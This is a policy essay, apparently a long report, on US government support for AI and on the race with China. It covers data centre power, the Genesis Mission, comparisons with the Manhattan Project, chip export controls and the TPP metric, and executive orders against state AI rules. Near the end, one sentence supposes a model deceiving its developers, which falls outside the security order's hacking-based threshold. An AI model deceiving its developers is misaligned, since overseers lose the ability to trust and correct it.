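In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Building a gigawatt of computing and its power supply takes much longer than choosing land, so the sites can have contributed little to today's frontier models. Keeping old power plants open has produced the quickest results. The plan warns against the "premature decommissioning" of plants the grid needs, as Utility Dive reported, and the energy secretary has used emergency powers to stop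 several from closing, starting with a coal plant in Michigan two months before the plan came out. Electricity customers pay the extra cost, so it doesn't appear in the federal budget.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump's executive order of November 2025, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, opens with a line about the AI race and then calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, says the aim is "to win and stay ahead in the AI race".

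The order's instructions are more modest. The Energy Department must build a platform that gives scientists supercomputers, federal data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and AI agents that can plan and run experiments. The department had 60 days to name at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to list the available computers, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one challenge. The order doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Only Congress can provide new money, so the order repeatedly makes the work "subject to available appropriations".

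Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). A Senate draft would provide up to about $467.8 million. Around 15 agencies have together committed more than $5 billion. "We are limited by funding," said Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission. He also denied reports that his office was diverting money from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

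The Genesis Mission has done a lot for a first year on this budget. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions, a new supercomputer called Lux at Oak Ridge, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners. One project will simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid in a day, and another will apply AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear plants. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced the latest round of projects. The 12 largest share $159 million, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). That is about $13 million each, enough for a good research team but far too little to train a frontier model.

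These are measures of activity, and it is too early to know whether the mission is speeding up science. The mission's stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

### Purchases and tax

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, using flexible agreements meant for prototypes. It said the contracts were needed to keep an advantage over America's adversaries. Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the government a year's use of their chatbots for $1, so for a time the companies were subsidising the government, presumably in the hope that officials would come to depend on the product.

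Tax treatment is probably worth more to the largest builders than any of these contracts. A July 2025 law lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment from its taxable profits in the first year. On $1 billion of chips, that cuts the year's federal tax bill by $210 million. Under the ordinary schedule for computers, the company would save the same total over six tax years. At an interest rate of 8%, having the money early is worth about $26 million, or 2.6% of the chips' price.

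The tax rule gives a small discount on an enormous amount of spending. If $400 billion of equipment qualified in one year, and the buyers had enough profit to deduct it from, the benefit would be worth a little over $10 billion, more than the government put into Intel. The rule does not depend on winning a race, and it also covers other equipment, such as a farmer's tractor.

### Which measures are industrial policy

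Chip grants, the chip plant credit and the stake in Intel easily meet Juhász, Lane and Rodrik's definition of industrial policy, because they pay for a particular kind of manufacturing in the United States. With the July awards, the government went further and chose between technologies. Loans to utilities also qualify, since they determine which power plants get built.

The permit measures mostly remove obstacles, but only for one industry. A general reform of environmental permits would help housing, railways and data centres alike, whereas faster permits only for data centres favour them over other projects. The measures are therefore a form of industrial policy, and they cost the government little. The $500 million threshold also favours the biggest builders. Early deduction of equipment costs, like any general tax cut, falls outside the definition of industrial policy, even though AI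 companies are buying the most equipment. Genesis influences researchers more than producers, and the government buys too little to influence the leading companies much.

None of these measures has superintelligence as its stated goal. Faster permits and more power for very large data centres come closest to serving it, because developers need such sites to train frontier models. But even when a data centre is approved in the name of the race, its permit doesn't prevent the owner from using it for other purposes, such as generating advertisements. Chip factories serve the goal less directly, and the Genesis projects less directly still. The Energy Department calls Lux its first "SI supercomputer", but only in the federal sense of the term.

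### The Manhattan Project comparison

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The fairest measure is cost as a share of the economy at the time. In their most expensive years, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of American output.

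*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports planned capital spending for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of as much as $740 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a total of more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. The 2026 shares in this table assume American output of about $32 trillion.

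| Effort | Spending | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | Federal | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | Federal | 0.4% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | Up to $740 billion, private | 2.3% |
| Agencies' commitments to Genesis so far | Over $5 billion, federal | 0.02% |
| Senate draft for Genesis, 2027 | $0.47 billion, federal | 0.0015% |

The four companies are spending almost six times as large a share of output as either federal project did at its peak. Some of the money goes to warehouses or to data centres abroad, but even half of it would be nearly three times the peak share. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* calculates that the whole moon programme would have cost $641.4 billion in 2019 if it had taken the same share of the economy. The equivalent for 2026 is about $950 billion, and the companies are spending over three quarters of that amount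 in a single year.

Genesis is tiny by comparison. To reach 0.4% of output, the government would have to spend about $128 billion a year, some 270 times the Senate's figure. No single budget line covers all federal spending on AI, but the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in its 2026 budget, much of it for drones. Adding all of that to the Genesis commitments gives only about 0.06% of output.

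AI is a more expensive undertaking than the Manhattan Project, but the federal part of it is much smaller. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each had one clear goal and one customer, the government. Federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s had several conflicting goals and depended on private buyers, and observers have generally judged it less successful. Genesis, with its 33 scientific challenges, looks more like the energy programme.

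Congress also treated the projects differently. In 1944 its leaders gave the War Department nearly unlimited funding for a weapon they knew almost nothing about. In 2026 Gil briefs committees and gives demonstrations but still can't get the money. His mission also lacks the long-term contracts and supply priority that the China commission recommended. Congress would probably budget very differently if it believed the country was in a race like the one for the bomb.

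### A national effort with private owners

No official has the authority over frontier AI that General Leslie Groves had over the Manhattan Project, where he could decide what to build and who would work on it. AI companies choose which models to train and whether to use their chips for research or for customers. Their goals overlap with the government's, since both want capable American models, but the companies also need revenue.

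Even as a customer, the government could not simply direct Anthropic's work. In February 2026, the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and Anthropic went to court.

If the investments fail, shareholders and lenders would lose money first, but the losses would reach many other people because a few technology companies make up a large part of the stock market and of many retirement savings. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a downturn among these companies could spread through the wider economy. The government has not promised to cover any losses. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal backstop for the industry's borrowing. David Sacks answered that there would be no federal bailout for AI,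 and OpenAI said it did not want one. It is hard to know whether officials would keep to that position in a crisis, because a government that calls AI a race it must win would find it difficult to let a leading developer collapse.

The public is therefore exposed to some losses and has a limited claim on profits, mainly through company taxes. The government can ask for more in exchange for its support. A grant can require repayment if the factory never opens, the kind of protection the government gave up at Intel. A lease on federal land can require the developer to pay for its own power, as Biden's order did, or to let government experts test a model before release. A contract can reserve computing time for public researchers or emergencies.

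Because the companies are spending $740 billion of their own money, the government has little leverage over them through funding and more through permits. A developer with cash and chips but no electricity will accept conditions that it would refuse for a grant, and federal, state and local authorities control most of what it still needs. The argument that the US is in a race makes these authorities less willing to use that leverage, because any condition can look like a delay that helps China.

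### Voters and electricity bills

On 3 November 2026, American voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

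The results show a gap in the federal plan. Washington can speed up its own environmental permits, but counties and towns control most land use, and states regulate local electricity rates. Building on federal land may avoid some local resistance, but it still requires power lines that cross other people's property. The results don't show that Americans oppose AI or reject the race with China, because these voters were deciding what to allow near their homes, and towns where nobody objected had no reason to hold a vote.

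Data centres can raise electricity bills in two ways. A utility that builds lines and power stations for a new customer may spread the cost over all its customers. Heavy demand also raises the price of power. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for the following year, and PJM's independent monitor blamed data centres for much of the increase.

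Trump says the companies should pay. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to build, bring or buy the power their data centres need and to pay for the grid upgrades they require. Keeping this promise would address the first problem directly and ease the second by adding supply. But the pledge is voluntary, and new power stations take years to build. It protects households only if state regulators write the same terms into the rates that data centres pay. Eight months after the signing, electricity bills were still one of the main complaints of the campaigns against data centres.

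## Who may buy American chips

The US government funds only a small part of American frontier AI, but it has far more influence over who else can build it. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The policy has reversed several times. In 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of one Nvidia chip to China and then allowed them again, and in January 2026 it opened the way for sales of a chip more than six times as powerful. In November 2026 it tightened the rules on renting chips abroad.

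### Why chips became the point of control

Advanced chips are physical goods made by a few companies, so officials can count them, inspect them and ask where they went. None of this is possible with research methods. A developer's chip supply is also a reasonable guide to what it can build.

In the 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, traces the controls to two ideas. One was "compute governance", which AI safety researchers developed to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. The other was the "choke point", a product that a rival needs and cannot replace. Triolo argues that in 2021 and 2022 a general concern about misuse turned into a policy aimed at China.

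The official reasons were more conventional. In the first rule, BIS (2022) cited China's military modernisation and its policy of sharing civilian technology with the armed forces. When it revised the rule a year later, BIS (2023) listed uses such as weapons design, hypersonic missiles and military planning, and also cited surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS scores each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

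TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Many AI chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one is used. The main threshold is a score of 4,800.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China in 2023. Its published specifications list 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion for the H200, but that figure counts on a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. TPP under the rule excludes this shortcut, so the H200's figure is halved to 1,979 trillion and its TPP is 15,832. The B200, included for comparison, is from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation.

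| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.5 times |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 7.5 times |

The Council on Foreign Relations likewise finds the H200 more than six times as powerful as the H20, but puts the H200 at nine times the permitted maximum. The Council is probably using a lower threshold of 1,600, which BIS introduced in 2023 for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area. Without this threshold, a company could buy several small chips and join them. The H200 is dense enough to fall under it, and scores 9.9 times 1,600.

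TPP doesn't account for memory speed, which matters a great deal when a model answers users because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each fragment of text. The H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, close to the H200's 4.8. So although the H20's TPP is only 15% of the H200's, it can do much more than 15% of the H200's work when serving customers.

### From the first ban to the diffusion rule

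Washington has tightened chip controls on China since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, but the early measures mostly targeted particular companies. The October 2022 rule covered the whole country. It applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on its measure of processing power and exchanged data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*.

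The 2023 revision ended the exemption for chips with slower connections. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, because BIS feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits. The Asia Society observes that fixed technical thresholds quickly become outdated as the industry advances, so officials have to keep adjusting them.

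In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the world market. BIS said the January 2025 "diffusion rule" was meant to regulate the spread of the most advanced AI models and "large clusters" of chips. The rule would have let 18 close partners buy freely, kept the ban on China and other countries under arms embargoes, and given most other countries a quota. The standard national quota was 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s. Companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 Trump's officials said they would not enforce the rule. They formally removed most of it only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

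### Licences in return for money

The next dispute was over Nvidia's H20 chip. The administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, largely because of its fast memory, and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. That arrangement had an obvious legal difficulty, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids the government from charging for licence applications.

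On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% fee. JD Supra reports that the fee also applied to a comparable AMD chip. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some of them to China.

This time officials designed the payment as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and every shipment for China has to pass through the United States for testing, so the government can charge 25% when the chips enter the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines the legal basis for the exchange. Whether or not a court would uphold it, the payment does not reduce the power of the chips that Chinese buyers receive.

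BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions. BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States in January 2026, which excludes new models designed for China. Shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers or delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must check the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

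### Beijing closes the door

Few of the chips reached China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that H200 exports there had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). BIS was not the main obstacle. In November The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

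China had set up its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first chips. Washington had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes Chinese officials encouraging a boycott of American chips "unless absolutely necessary".

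On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200s to China, but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the previous quarter's licensed sales at $2.4 billion. The United States had approved 10 Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. About 600,000 more were reportedly still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already cleared them.

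The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the usual price of an H200. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those sales, or the estimate is too high. If the estimate is right, the stockpile has more than three times the computing power that American Affairs attributed to xAI's site in Memphis.

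### Smuggled and rented chips

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to smuggle one or rent one abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and American investigators suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped on to Malaysia. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

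The case caused a dispute inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. When BIS (2026) announced its next rule, it acknowledged, unusually for an agency, that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

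That rule took effect on 19 November and deals mainly with rented chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. This is about 760 H200s, enough for a research group but far too few to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between sites. Those already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions.

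Many in Congress want to go further. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would put remote access under export control law, so a later administration could not simply drop it. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences to export advanced chips to China, requiring the Commerce Department to track chips after sale, and compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chip-making equipment.

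### Chips for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, and Trump has used that requirement to make deals with them. During his visit in May 2025, the Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. A preliminary agreement reported at the time would have let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. Biden's diffusion rule would have set the standard quota at about 50,000 H200s over three years.

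The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 advanced Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

G42 is good evidence that access to American chips can win concessions. The company had close links with Chinese suppliers, but it agreed under American pressure to remove Huawei equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The Gulf states also have money and power stations, which American developers need. The danger is that chips or computing time could still reach Chinese users, and that a large part of America's AI capacity would depend on the goodwill of two foreign monarchies.

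### A shortage and a substitute

Chinese developers say the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research. Both would benefit from looser controls, so they have reason to stress the shortage. But the behaviour of Chinese firms supports their complaints, since these firms pay to rent chips in other countries and took the H200s that Beijing allowed.

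The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. CSIS cites a forecast that domestic suppliers would hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026, up from the 41% that Kyle Chan reported for 2025. BIS conceded in 2023 that Chinese suppliers might fill the gaps, but argued that it had restricted products that China needed and could not make.

Jin and colleagues looked for a different effect, a turn towards open-weight models. They counted how often developers "forked" projects (copied them for their own use) on the software-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around four American measures: the CHIPS Act, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and a further tightening in December 2024. For projects related to language models, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 among developers they associated with China and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United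 States. The gap was widest around the controls that directly limited access to computing power. After 2022 Chinese researchers also published more papers, relative to Americans, on running AI with less compute.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from these figures. The researchers did not know where most developers were, so they assigned them to a country by the time of day they were active. Any activity from midnight until just before 6 p.m. counted as Chinese. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, and if the study did too, its "Chinese" group includes Europe's whole working day and the American morning. The release of DeepSeek V3 on 26 December 2024, little more than three weeks after the last of the four measures, could also have caused a burst of copying by itself. The comparison of research papers uses totals rather than shares, so growth in Chinese AI research would produce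 some increase on its own.

Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and they note that both governments encouraged open-source AI before the controls. Their findings support, at most, the conclusion that a shortage of chips probably made open-weight models more attractive in China, where companies already had commercial reasons to publish them.

### Triolo's case and the defenders' answer

Triolo thinks the whole policy is a mistake. He estimates that it has cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which they could have spent on research, and he points out that China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. China's leading AI developers, he writes, are civilian companies with little or no connection to the army. In his view, the controls also prevent a worldwide agreement on AI safety and raise the risk of conflict over Taiwan.

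He is most persuasive on retaliation. If Lutnick did delay action on Megaspeed for fear of upsetting Beijing, Chinese pressure was already limiting Washington's enforcement of its own rules. The industry's losses are harder to see, since Nvidia became the world's most valuable company while the controls were in force. The controls also haven't prevented all cooperation, because the two governments agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

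Defenders of the controls answer the point about civilian companies by saying that civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. BIS argued in 2023 that China's sharing of technology between the two had made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civilian purposes. When someone objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips, BIS accepted that some may, but said that the most advanced weapons, and the supercomputers that help design them, need better ones. David Feith, a former national security official under Trump, told Congress in June 2026 that H200s are well beyond anything China can produce at scale. If so, selling them gives China chips it could not soon make itself.

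The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that selling H200s to China could also delay chips for American buyers. The H200 and the B200 use the same kind of memory, which is scarce. If suppliers could not make any more of it, 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Measured by TPP, American buyers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. The BIS rule is supposed to prevent such delays, but it relies on exporters to certify that none will occur.

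### Denying chips or selling dependence

American policy aims to keep computing power from a rival and to have the world, including that rival, depend on American products. These aims conflict when the customer is Chinese. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales, Kessler said in the agency's press release that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

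The argument for selling chips to China is reasonable. Engineers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch, and every chip they buy from Nvidia is one that Huawei doesn't sell. A supplier can also threaten to stop selling. But this dependence takes years to build and even longer to become useful. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years would see no benefit in it, because the chips would help China during the only years that mattered, and the United States couldn't take them back.

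Supporters of the sales can reply that the H200 is a generation old, so the United States stays ahead. In 2022, Jake Sullivan rejected this "sliding scale" approach of staying a couple of generations ahead, saying it left too small a lead. Chinese developers can also make up for older chips by buying more of them. Only about 2.3 H200s match the TPP of one B200, although they use more electricity and are harder to run together.

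Selling advanced chips to China therefore makes sense to someone who thinks the race is for market share, as David Sacks does, or who expects superintelligence to take decades. It does not fit Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, though his department's part in the November rule is consistent with that claim.

A long timetable weakens the case for denial too, because it gives China time to build a chip industry that American rules can't reach. The worst course is probably to alternate between banning sales and allowing them. Beijing learned from three years of bans not to rely on American chips, so when Washington offered the H200, Chinese officials limited how many their companies could take. The chips that the United States sold gave China computing power but did little to make it dependent on American suppliers.

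## How the race argument is used against regulation and delay

American officials restrict chip exports to stay ahead of China, and many of them oppose restrictions on American developers for the same reason. They argue that regulation helps China by slowing American companies while China keeps going. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In Abiri's description, its supporters want to win the race first and deal with any problems later, betting that each month gained does more for national security than any safety rule could.

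The race argument against a rule holds only if the rule would slow developers of frontier models enough to threaten the American lead, and if losing some or all of that lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent. People who make the argument seldom quantify any of these effects.

### From break-ups to AI

The argument is older than ChatGPT. Abiri reports that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony answered calls to break up Facebook by describing American technology companies as a key national asset and warning that a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones. In 2021 a dozen former national security officials used a similar argument when they urged House leaders to oppose antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies. The AI Now Institute has traced the argument through disputes about privacy as well as antitrust.

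In these cases the speakers treated harm to a company as harm to the country. Breaking up Facebook would have hurt Facebook, but several smaller companies might have invented as much as one large one. The argument against privacy laws is a little stronger, since a strict law could limit training data. But China passed its own broad personal data law in 2021.

With AI, the race argument became a standard reply to safety rules. In an essay against such rules, quoted by Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with federal agencies. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws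 on frontier models. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favoured regulation, told senators in 2023 that an American pause would hand AI's power to adversaries.

Abiri finds a narrower version in China, whose 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a proposal to license every service in advance but kept security assessments and political controls on content.

### How much a rule slows the frontier

Many AI rules barely affect the training of frontier models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Writing a plan takes staff time but doesn't reduce the number of chips available for training.

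Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. His evidence comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms test products under supervision, and those firms reached the market 40% faster than firms using the standard process. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

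These examples show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but not that a regulated company is faster than an unregulated one. The firms in the British scheme may also have been stronger to begin with. And a frontier model that waited 9.9 months for approval could be out of date by the time it was released. Abiri presents one survey as AI-specific evidence, but it is about investors in digital assets, a term that usually means cryptocurrencies. He is more convincing when he concedes that bad rules do damage, as when American banks' costs rose by more than $50 billion a year after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

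He also challenges the idea that Chinese companies face no rules. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. Later models cleared the process within weeks, once companies knew which documents to submit.

Better estimates exist for rules aimed directly at the frontier. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to assess "waiting periods", during which a developer may not use a new, more capable model to help build the next one. The figures below are medians from very wide ranges. Those for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

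| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Starting a pretraining run six weeks late, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay. The effect of a delay therefore depends much more on whether researchers can keep using their best AI model in the meantime than on how long the delay lasts.

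### Whether the delay changes who leads

Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese models. If China did not slow down, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up a good part of that lead, though not necessarily all of it. A ten-month approval process might end it.

Abiri thinks the lead is too short to be worth protecting at the expense of safety. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. A short lead supports both sides, because even a modest rule could put China in front, but being in front is worth less when the other side soon catches up. An opponent of regulation has to show that a rule could end the lead and that, without the rule, the lead would last long enough to be worth keeping.

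The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers' speed does not depend on American speed. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that slowing American laboratories would probably also slow foreign open models. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries are improving at the same rate. If American developers halve their speed and Chinese developers carry on as before, the lead is gone in 12 months. But if half of Chinese progress depends on copying American work, that half also slows by half, so China's speed falls to three quarters of what it was and the lead lasts 24 months. Nobody knows the real share, and the essay calls its own argument speculation.

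### The order against state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump tried to get much the same result without Congress.

Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025) says the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, its AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order puts pressure on the states instead. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department must list the laws it considers onerous, and states with listed laws can lose some federal broadband money. Agencies must also consider making other grants conditional on states not passing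 or enforcing such laws. The order also tells Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

The order's complaints have little to do with frontier AI. It says that 50 sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, but start-ups build very few frontier models. Its main example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which applies to AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The objection that this law might make models give false answers, whether right or wrong, does not depend on competition with China.

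Of all state measures, limits on data centres are the most likely to slow frontier AI development. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro now requires developers to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment, and to get local approval before the state will review their permits, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*. But under the order, Trump's advisers must exempt most state rules on data centre infrastructure from the law they draft, along with rules on child safety and states' own use of AI. The task force has no such exemptions, so it could still sue over these rules.

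The order contains a sound argument. If several states each required a different test of the same model before release, the tests could add up to a serious delay, and a single federal test would be quicker. But that is a reason to write a federal standard before overriding state laws, and the order takes up the state laws first.

### An order on security

Six months later, the same rivalry led to some new duties. Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), repeats that America leads because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but adds that advanced AI creates new national security problems.

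Most of the duties fall on the government. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their computer systems and to form a clearing house that would find software flaws and organise repairs. The National Security Agency was to use classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

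All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. It could delay a release by a month at most, and it places no limit on what a company does with the model internally during that month. By Lifland's reasoning, it would hardly hinder frontier research.

The order still counts against the view that safety rules and national strength conflict. A model that can break into computers endangers the country that built it, because someone may steal or misuse it, so officials trying to win a race have good reason to inspect it. Their interest is narrow, though. The order's threshold for a covered model depends on hacking ability, so a model would not meet it merely by deceiving its developers.

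### A front-runner asks to slow down

Amodei had long defended some version of the race argument. In an earlier essay, he wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue. On 12 September 2026 he changed his position, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

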